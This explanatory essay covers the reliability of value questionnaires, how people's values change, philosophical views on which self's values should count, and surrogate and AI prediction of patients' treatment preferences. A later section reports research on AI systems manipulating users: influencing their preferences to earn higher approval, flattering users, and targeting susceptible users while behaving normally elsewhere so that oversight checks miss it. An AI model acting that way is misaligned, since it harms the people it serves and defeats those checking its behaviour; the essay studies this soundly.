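Researchers commonly accept a scale if its reliability is at least 0.70, and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found 90 citations of the book in 11 journals from 2000 to 2004, 40 of them for the 0.70 cut-off. They checked the book and found that Nunnally recommended 0.70 only for the early stages of research, to save time and energy. He recommended 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions about individuals, he recommended at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95, because even at 0.90 the standard error is almost a third of the standard deviation.

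Lance and colleagues also point out that Nunnally did not tie these figures to any particular reliability statistic. The choice of statistic makes a large difference for the invented value scale, on which traits have a variance of 0.7, occasion effects 0.3 and the errors of single questions 1.5. Ten questions on one day give an alpha of 0.87, which is above the standard for basic research. The correlation between two such days is 0.61, which is too low even for early research. Asking unlimited questions each day would raise it only to 0.70. A researcher would have to average ten questions a day over six days to reach 0.90, and over thirteen days to reach 0.95.

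Reliability also depends on how much the people in a sample differ. If a population with a trait variance of 2.0 instead of 0.7 answered the same ten questions, reliability would rise from 0.61 to 0.82, although each person's score would be no more precise. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to judge a test's precision for individuals by whether its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90, and recommends looking at the standard error of measurement instead. Whether a given standard error is too large depends on the decision the score is used for.

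### Whether one value ranks above another

Suppose someone's ten-question scores are 4.5 for security and 4.0 for freedom. Each score has an error variance of 0.45 as an estimate of the trait. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has an error variance of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.95 points. The measured gap of 0.5 is about half a standard error, so there is a 30% chance that this person actually values freedom more. A user who relied on alpha would calculate a standard error of 0.55 for the difference and put the chance at 18%. The gap would have to be 1.56 points for the true chance to fall to 5%.

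The errors in the two scores may be correlated. If a cheerful mood raises both scores, part of the error cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two occasion effects, the chance of a reversal falls to 26%. A frightening week might instead raise security and lower freedom. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance of a reversal rises to 32%.

The 30% is also based on a flat prior, meaning that every possible gap between the two values was equally likely before the person answered. But researchers know roughly how values are distributed. If both values have the same average in the population and people's true levels of the two are unrelated, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the chance of a reversal is 34%. The chance falls to 17% if the average person rates security one point above freedom, and rises to 55% if the average person rates freedom one point higher,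 in which case the person's measured order is more likely wrong than right. Using population averages makes profiles more accurate overall but makes people with unusual priorities look more ordinary than they are.

### Whether a person has changed

Psychotherapists face a similar problem when a client's score improves after treatment. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a reliable change index, which divides the change in a person's score by the standard error of the difference between two scores:

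index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r))),

where SD is the standard deviation across people and r the reliability. If nobody had really changed, only 5% of people would have an index beyond ±1.96. In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a retest reliability of 0.80. The standard error of the difference is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, so the change counts as reliable.

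Scores on the invented scale have a standard deviation of 1.07 points and a retest correlation of 0.61. A person's score must therefore change by 1.86 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations, before the reliable change index exceeds 1.96.

Researchers disagree about which reliability to use in the formula. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022) reports that Jacobson and Truax recommended the test-retest correlation, but many later researchers have used alpha because estimating it takes only one session. With an alpha of 0.87, the threshold on the invented scale drops to 1.07 points. About a quarter of people would then exceed it from one day to another without any change in their traits. Most of these changes would reflect real differences in the person's value state, since the answers differed by more than the questions' imprecision can easily explain.

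McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, criticises the index for missing real changes. One cause is that anything that changed between the test and the retest counts as error. In simulations in the article's supplement (2023), modest real fluctuations made the index's threshold 17% too high for a questionnaire with a true reliability of 0.80 and 89% too high for one with a true reliability of 0.96.

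That is a serious fault in a measure of how depressed a patient is this week. It matters less when testing whether a value trait has drifted, because a temporary departure should not count as lasting change. For this purpose, the retest correlation should come from an interval long enough for occasion effects to fade but too short for much drift, perhaps a few weeks.

Even then, the index misses most real change. In the supplement's example, a person whose true score changes by one standard error of the difference (0.95 points on the invented scale) has a 17% chance of passing the threshold. Among people who pass it, the measured change is on average 2.5 times the true change, so their next score will probably look like a relapse.

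Drift in values is usually smaller than that. At Conley's annual stability of 0.98, a trait typically changes by 0.51 points over ten years. About 8% of people would pass the threshold after ten years, compared with 5% if nobody had changed. An index below 1.96 is therefore almost no evidence that an old profile is still accurate.

A lower threshold is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* gives 1.65 and 0.994 as alternatives to 1.96 for users who need less certainty. On the invented scale, 1.65 corresponds to a change of 1.57 points, which 10% of unchanged people would exceed, and 0.994 corresponds to a change of 0.94 points, which 32% would exceed. Even 32% may be acceptable if a false alarm leads only to another short questionnaire, but probably not if it leads software to replace someone's stored priorities.

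The index also ignores elapsed time. To find abrupt shifts, Helmich (2024), in *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index*, raises the threshold for changes that take longer, from 13 points over one week to 19 over two on a depression scale. Someone looking for drift should instead lower the threshold as the gap grows, because a lasting change is more likely after a long gap. If a score on the invented scale rises by one point, the best guess at the lasting rise, at Conley's rate, is 0.03 points if the measurements are one year apart and 0.22 points if they are ten years apart.

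### How many questions to ask in one session

Each session has a fixed cost, such as reaching the person and getting them to sit down, plus a cost per question. For a fixed budget, longer sessions mean fewer days. If occasion effects on different days are independent, the long-run trait is estimated most precisely with

n = √((session cost ÷ question cost) × (E ÷ S))

questions per session, where E is the error variance of one question and S the occasion variance. If a session costs as much as 20 questions, and E ÷ S is 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5, the best number is √100, or 10. All the designs in the table cost as much as 120 questions.

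| Design | Standard error | Correlation with the trait | Chance that a gap of 0.5 is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, 100 questions | 0.56 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 2 days, 40 questions each | 0.41 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 3 days, 20 questions each | 0.35 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 4 days, 10 questions each | 0.34 | 0.93 | 15% |
| 5 days, 4 questions each | 0.37 | 0.92 | 17% |

Survey organisations use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each village or neighbourhood. Neighbours resemble each other, so interviewing another person in the same place adds less information than visiting another place, just as asking another question on the same day adds less than measuring on another day. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) takes the formula from a 1977 textbook by William Cochran. It recommends ten interviews per area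 when adding an area costs as much as 20 interviews and neighbours' answers correlate at 0.16. The invented scale is nearly the same case, with occasion effects making up 0.17 of the variance that remains once the trait is removed (0.3 of 1.8).

Aliaga and Ren also show that the exact number of interviews per area isn't critical. A survey in Haiti interviewed 33 women per area when the best number was 13, which made the standard error only 11% larger than it could have been for the same money. On the invented scale, asking five or twenty questions per session instead of ten makes the standard error about 5% larger.

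The formula treats one value at a time, but a profile covers several. With ten values, each round of one extra question per value adds ten questions to the session. If the overhead of a session is equivalent to 20 questions, it is equivalent to only two such rounds. The best number of questions per value is then √(2 × 5), or about three, which is also the number used in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

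A researcher needs an estimate of S before using the formula. If S were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the best number for a single value would rise from 10 to about 24. The format of the questions can matter as much as the day they are asked. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) estimates how dependable profiles of AI models' preferences are, with 1 being perfect. Profiles from five instruments, each repeated five times, scored 0.35. Ten repetitions of each instrument would raise this to 0.38, while ten instruments would raise it to 0.52. A second questionnaire format might also correct errors in people's profiles that measuring on more days would not.

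### What a wrong profile costs

An error in a profile causes a loss only if it changes a choice. Expected loss is the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one, judged by the person's true values. It depends on how likely a wrong choice is and how much worse that choice would be.

Suppose someone chooses a job by giving a weight w to security and 1 − w to helping others.

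| Job | Security | Helping others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 9 |

Job B is worse than A in both respects, so rejecting it doesn't require a profile. Job A is better than C whenever w is above one third. If the estimate of w is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.15, there is a 4% chance that C is better, and the expected loss from choosing A is 0.01 points. If the estimate is 0.40 with the same standard error, the chance is 33% and the expected loss is 0.19 points. Although the two profiles are equally precise, the first is good enough for this choice and the second may not be.

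The same calculation applies to the choice between security and freedom. Suppose one option offers one more unit of security and the other offers one more unit of freedom. The loss from a wrong choice is then the true difference in importance between the two values. The table assumes ten questions per value on one day, independent errors and a flat prior.

| Measured gap | Chance that the true order is reversed | Expected loss |
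|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 0.02 |

The expected loss is also the most that further information could be worth, since perfect knowledge of the person's values would remove all of it. At a gap of 0.5, asking ten questions per value on a second day would remove about 0.09 of the 0.18 expected loss on average. Asking unlimited extra questions on the first day would remove only about 0.05.

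How much these amounts matter depends on the stakes. A loss of 0.18 does not justify another questionnaire when someone is choosing a film, but it could when they are choosing a career. The calculation includes only losses judged by the profile owner's own standards, so it leaves out what a kidney patient could lose from a wrong prediction.

### When to stop, return or start again

Within one session, a questioner can stop after about the number of questions the formula gives, or earlier if the decision is already clear. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* describes a rule for stopping early, which allows a test to end once the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the pass mark. For a value profile, the pass mark would be the point at which the preferred option changes.

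This rule works only with the right standard error. An adaptive program calculates the standard error from one day's answers, and after ten questions on the invented scale it would get 0.39. It could then stop when the estimate was 0.76 points from the cut-off, having calculated a 2.5% risk that the person belongs on the other side. The risk for the person's trait is actually 13%. With the correct standard error of 0.67, the program would not stop until the estimate was 1.31 points from the cut-off.

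When most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the occasion, further measurement should wait for another day. The standard error of a one-day estimate cannot fall below √0.3, or 0.55 points, so an estimate that stays within 1.07 points of the cut-off cannot satisfy the rule that day. Another session, held well after the first, is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent outweighs the burden of holding it.

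A profile is out of date once drift has made it too inaccurate for its use. One possible cutoff is when drift has doubled the original error variance. The times below show how long that would take if traits on the invented scale drifted as slowly as the religious values of Kelly's couples, or as fast as their social values.

| Original profile | At the rate for religious values | At the rate for social values |
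|---|---|---|
| 10 questions on one day | 33 years | 10 years |
| 10 questions on each of four days | 7 years | 2 years |

The four-day profile reaches this point sooner because it starts with much less error. It is still the more accurate of the two, but its owner has to update it more often to keep its initial precision.

As a profile ages, it can become too inaccurate for choices between values with close scores while remaining good enough for choices where the gap is wide. In a new four-day profile, a gap of 0.8 between two values has a 5% chance of being reversed. If the two values drift independently at Conley's rate, that chance rises to 18% after ten years, while a gap of 1.5 would still have only a 4% chance. A major event such as migration is a reason to ask again sooner, and once more after the person has settled.

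### Describing a group and deciding for one person

Errors that are unacceptable in one person's profile can cancel in a group average. If 1,000 people each answer a single question from the invented scale, the standard error of their average is √(2.5/1,000), or 0.05 points. A single answer has a standard error of 1.34 points as an estimate of one person's trait. The group average is this precise only if people's occasion effects are independent. A pandemic that makes everyone value security more shifts the average no matter how many people answer.

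Researchers studying a group can also compensate for a poor measure by recruiting more people. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) works through an example in which an extra measure costs $1,000, an extra respondent costs $10, and $5,000 is available. If the existing measure has a reliability of 0.75, the best use of the money is one more measure and 400 more respondents. If its reliability is 0.40, the best use is two more measures and 300 more respondents, which still spends most of the money on respondents. Someone making a decision for one person doesn't have this option, because other people's answers are little help in estimating how that person differs from them.

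Unreliable scores also weaken correlations, but researchers can often tolerate this too. If a value trait correlates 0.40 with a perfectly measured outcome, a ten-question score with a reliability of 0.61 will correlate with it at 0.40 × √0.61, or 0.31. Detecting the weaker correlation takes roughly two thirds more participants.

Larger samples do not correct every error in group results. On the invented scale, about 12% of people have a true score more than one point above average. Because measurement error spreads the scores out, 18% will score that high on a ten-question survey, even if a million people take it. A government that used such scores to estimate how many citizens value security far more than average would overestimate the number by half.

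A precise group average can also hide opposite changes in individuals. Blampied gives an example of 25 people whose symptom scores fell by an average of 3.3 points. By the reliable change index, nine had improved, three had deteriorated, and the other 13 had not clearly changed.

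## Which of a person's changing values should count

Two profiles of the same person can differ and both be accurate if the person changed between them. In the earlier choice between jobs, the secure job A was better than job C, which does more to help others, if the weight on security was above one third. If a woman's weight on security is 0.7 at age 30 and 0.4 at age 50, A is better by both profiles, so it doesn't matter which one is used. If her weight at 50 is 0.2 instead, her earlier values favour A, her latest values favour C, and an average of the two favours A. Asking her more questions could measure both weights more precisely, but wouldn't determine which values to follow.

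Besides the latest values and an average, philosophers have considered the values a person had when making a commitment, the values they would endorse on reflection, and the values they will have when the consequences arrive. None of these gives acceptable answers in every case.

### The latest values and past desires

The usual reason for following a person's latest values is that the person holds them now and formed them with more experience. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes Brandt and also R. M. Hare, who wanted to drive trains as a small boy. Hare asked whether that wish should count at all if someone offered him the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

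Derek Parfit found past desires harder to dismiss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he recalls that what he most wanted when young was to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Many desires are not like this. Someone who wanted an ice cream an hour ago but no longer does loses nothing by not getting one. But if a person's good consists in having their desires fulfilled, and all times of life count equally, Parfit would have a reason to write poems he no longer wanted to write, which he thought implausible.

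Pettigrew argues that past desires sometimes count because of what people gave up for them. In his example, Blandine spent years practising music instead of seeing her friends, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. She recently lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Her earlier efforts won her a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the wishes behind them, as she might to those of a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her. Unlike Blandine, though, the grandmother never abandoned her wishes. Pettigrew replies that a person is a series of selves, and that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values until it ceased to exist. This reply won't convince anyone who thinks of Blandine as one person who changed her mind.

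The latest values are also a poor guide if they are only a passing value state. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If only his latest values count, he should call one. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed and fear is pulling him away from them. Brenda, another atheist, converts after standing day after day before Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she is dying. Her change seems genuine, and few people would say she should act on her old atheism. An answer given once, under pressure, is weak evidence of a person's latest values when there are no later answers to compare it with.

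### Holding people to an earlier commitment

Parfit's best-known example in favor of following earlier values concerns a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He plans to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as a "corrupted later self". Years later he asks her to revoke the document, and Parfit thinks she is right to refuse.

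Parfit's reason comes from his theory of personal identity. Overlapping memories, intentions and traits connect a person to their past, and these connections can weaken. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later self cannot release her from it, just as a person cannot release her from a promise she made to someone else.

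Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also counts against the young man. If his later self is someone else, he had no right to give away that person's inheritance, because nobody can bind another person by making a promise. The wife is also some twenty years older and may no longer be the self who promised. And the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he may have kept some right to release her.

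Beck's objections are good, but the wife has a simpler reason to refuse. Her husband foresaw this request and asked her to ignore it, and that reason holds even if he is the same person throughout. An earlier value should count most when the person anticipated a particular change and decided in advance how others should respond, which someone who only filled in a questionnaire at 30 has not done.

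### What the person would endorse on reflection

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want the craving to determine what they do. Frankfurt held that such an addict identifies with the wish to abstain, so the craving acts on them almost like an outside force. For a value profile, this suggests asking people which values they want to have as well as which they have. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does.

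Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, and asked why they should outrank the others. Second-order desires can also change. If in ten years Giang no longer wants to resemble Gail, someone choosing for him faces two conflicting second-order desires as well as two conflicting sets of values.

Ideal-advisor theories try to avoid this by appealing to what a better-informed version of the person would want. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed and clear-thinking Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for him. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives a similar account of reasons for action. Smith stresses that the ideal self is an adviser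 rather than an example to copy. A calm squash player would shake the winner's hand after losing. But if the actual player is angry enough to hit the winner, his calm self might advise him to leave the court.

These theories work well when someone is mistaken about a fact, as Lonnie is. They are less helpful when someone's priorities have changed, because there may be no single ideal self to consult. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised versions of this problem. To compare two lives fully, an advisor would have to know what it is like to live each one, which is sometimes impossible. Nobody can know what it is like to live in a closed religious community, unaware of any alternative, while also knowing the alternatives. The order in which someone learns about different lives may also affect which they prefer. A woman could therefore reach different conclusions by reflecting at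 30 and at 50, without making a mistake either time.

Smith believed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but nobody can check this, because nobody is fully rational. In practice, researchers can correct a person's factual mistakes, present the arguments on each side, and see what the person still wants. If reflection from several starting points leads to the same answer, that answer deserves more trust than an unconsidered one.

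### The values a person will have later

Sometimes a person's later values should clearly decide the choice. Pettigrew imagines that Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the rides today, but he probably will not enjoy them at ninety.

The rule fails when a choice gives a person the values that lead them to approve of it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty if she becomes pregnant now. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will probably love that child and be glad she did not have a different one, so her later approval is no reason to become pregnant now. A choice can also change a person's values so that they regret it. Cheragh knows that writing her novel would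 raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot know what their later values will be like. Becoming a parent, for example, can teach someone something they could not have learned otherwise, and can also change what they care about most. One reply is to treat future values as another uncertainty and use other parents' experience to estimate how likely each outcome is. Paul objects that relying on such estimates leaves out the person's own point of view. She suggests people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

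People's forecasts of their own values are not very reliable either. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people and found that they reported changing more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. For values, they asked some participants how much ten basic values had changed and others how much those values would change. The gap suggests that people underestimate how much they will change, though they may also exaggerate how much they have changed.

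*Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) reports four studies in which a total of 934 people rated the importance of their values in the past, present and future side by side. Younger people thought that self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness were all becoming more important to them, even though the first two usually change in opposite directions. Some of these expectations are probably wrong, since openness to change fell in the German general-population panel as people moved from youth into middle age.

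The fourth study, of 520 British adults, also asked about intended behaviour, such as giving time or money to charity or trying new foods. With centred scores, expected future values predicted future intentions for all four higher-order groups, even after accounting for present values. Standardised coefficients ranged from 0.19 for self-transcendence to 0.59 for self-enhancement. With raw scores, this held only for openness (0.38) and self-enhancement (0.68), while present values predicted intentions related to conservation.

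A profile of present values therefore leaves out the expected values that people use when they plan. But participants reported their expected values and their intentions in the same sitting, so someone who pictured an ambitious future self would have answered both with that self in mind. The results do not show that these people will have the values they expect or act on their intentions. Asking about the future can also affect ratings of the present. In the second study, students who rated all three periods rated openness in the present at 5.02 on average, compared with 4.03 among students who rated only the present.

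### Weighing past, present and future selves

A simple average over time weights every moment of life equally and cancels some temporary variation. But it also gives values more weight merely because a person held them for longer. Someone who gives up a prejudice after thirty years would have to wait another thirty before their new view counted as much as the old one. An average can also produce a compromise that the person never wanted.

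Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's selves at different times like members of a group. Each self has utilities, which are numbers for how strongly that self wants each outcome. The person takes a weighted average of these utilities across the selves, then uses their present beliefs to work out which option has the highest expected value.

Pettigrew illustrates this with Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. The police job offers little room for self-direction, but she expects to value conformity more if she takes it. Her present utilities are 3 for the police job and 5 for the conservation job. If she joins the police, her utility for that job will rise to 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Leaving her past aside, let w be the weight on her future self and 1 − w the weight on her present self. The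 police job is then worth

3(1 − w) + 10w = 3 + 7w,

and the conservation job is worth 5 whatever the weight. Aneri should join the police if w is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

The calculation requires utilities on a common scale. If a 10 from the future police officer expressed only as much enthusiasm as a 6 from Aneri today, w would have to exceed two thirds. Her value profiles, raw or centred, cannot show how the two selves' scales compare. Pettigrew rejects the simple remedy of scoring each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, because a man who imagined a new and more terrible disaster would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more.

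The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew considers a would-be parent whose utility, now and at every later date, is 2 for adopting a child and 1 for not adopting. Adopting then has the higher value however the dates are weighted. But how much the parent values introversion or extroversion will change as they learn what the child is like. If the calculation treats adopting an introvert and adopting an extrovert as separate outcomes and weights three dates equally, the value of adopting falls to 0, below that of not adopting. Pettigrew replies that the description must include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

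Choosing the weights is even harder. If all of a person's selves get equal weight, someone who could learn to value an oppressive society strongly enough should do that rather than make the society slightly less oppressive. Pettigrew finds this monstrous in some cases, so he gives less weight to selves whose values on the relevant outcomes are further from the person's present ones. For example, Fernando can make a binding commitment now to donate 10% of his pension to charity, but he expects to regret it when he retires. His later values get little weight because they are so different from his present ones, so he should make the commitment.

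Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* reverses the case. Fernanda now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits, but expects to prefer charity when she retires. Pettigrew's argument implies that she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this because it requires only that the weights add up to one, but this also means it gives little guidance to someone unsure what weights to use. The weighted average is still useful for identifying exactly what people disagree about. In Aneri's case, people who agree on the utilities need only decide whether her future self deserves a weight above 0.29.

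### A system that can change the values it serves

Aneri's values change because of a job she chooses for herself. An AI system that acts for her and can affect her values could score well by making her easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates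 a step. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore score differently under the person's earlier and later reward functions. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, someone must decide which scores to use.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now scores seeing them at −100, but seeing them would make him a believer who scores seeing more at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. A system that adds up Bob's scores at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps by showing him the theories, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

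Using only initial scores protects Bob, but it doesn't protect someone who starts out as a believer, because the system would try to keep that person a believer. Relying on initial scores can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into Derek, who longs to write poetry but would hate a poet's life once he had it. By his initial values, the system should push him into that life and keep him there.

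They compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing the person to get higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old values or cause later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping the person develop further |
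| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct, such as an ideal self's | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

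Several of these resemble existing training methods. Training a recommender system on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with one possible, irreversible change in the person. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average score above the best achievable without it. But a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which pleases users immediately but gradually destroys their trust.

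ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. It accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome, but in Bob's case it permits none, because his present self objects to any exposure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to clearly welcome actions and risk it doing very little, or judge which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk being wrong.

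They cannot get that judgment from the mathematics. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a child who hates violin practice and comes to love it, and many people would approve of the teacher's influence in that case. The model cannot directly represent a second-order desire, such as the child's wish to become someone who enjoys practising. It also excludes ideal selves that the person could never become, and assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning.

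Later work has tested part of this analysis. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so checks on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

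After their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, the average of the two, or none of these. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed, and that an AI should ignore changes due to tiredness or inattention and follow those that come from further thought or newly adopted values. This rule is sensible when the AI had no part in the change. It does not settle Bob's case, because he could think carefully and sincerely about the conspiracy theories while relying on material the system selected for him.

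## Acting for a person on the basis of a stored profile

Doctors often have to treat people who are unconscious or too ill to decide. A relative or other representative, called a surrogate, then tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers have tested surrogates' predictions for decades, so medicine has the longest record of how well one person can act on another's values. An AI assistant that acts on stored preferences faces the same problem, but it can usually ask the person.

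### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

In the usual test, people who can still decide say whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined conditions, and their surrogates separately predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

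Individual studies differ on whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists one study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were clearly more accurate, and another in which hearing the patient talk about values helped. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research on couples in which advance planning did not predict how accurately people reported their partner's wishes.

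Surrogates can also score well without knowing much about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for another.

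*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that uses no information about the patient's character or past. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, but surrogates who had known the patient for years did no better than a rule that fits most Americans.

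### How stable treatment choices are

Part of the surrogates' error comes from patients who change their answers. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a later review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, found more change. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Among the better studies, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who did so.

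Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic. But they counted a patient as unstable after even one change, so more assessments would raise the unstable share even if nobody's usual view changed. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a 24% chance of changing their answer between two assessments, and a 65% chance of changing it at least once across seven. If patients' views were drifting, we would expect the share who changed to rise with the length of follow-up, but it did not. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out drift, but the pattern looks more like repeated departures from a usual answer. Several studies linked changes to patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis, which can all vary from week to week.

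Given these figures, 100% accuracy is an unfair target for surrogates. If a patient gives the same answer to 75% of yes-or-no questions when asked again, a perfect model of their usual answers would be right between 75% and 85% of the time. Surrogates' 68% accuracy is still below this range, though the studies of surrogates' accuracy and of patients' consistency used different patients and questions.

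### Predicting a patient's choice from data

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey a large population about treatment choices, attitudes and personal characteristics. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient wanted.

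Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would rest on facts about other people instead of the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed further training a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The model would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how much they wanted their family involved, and how sure they were about both.

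This proposal drew more than fifteen published responses, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues address in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). One objection is that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a language model's prediction. Another is that the model may fall back on views common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that these are technical problems, which researchers should investigate by building and testing a predictor.

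A harder objection is that nobody can check the prediction with an unconscious patient. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a surrogate's prediction either. They suggest testing all methods on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. They also argue that a predictor no more accurate than surrogates could still be faster, ease the burden on relatives, and help patients who have no one to speak for them.

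Their optimism about accuracy rests partly on a misleading figure of about 85% for the agents built from interviews. That figure is normalized accuracy. Raw accuracy was only about 66% in the study's later revision.

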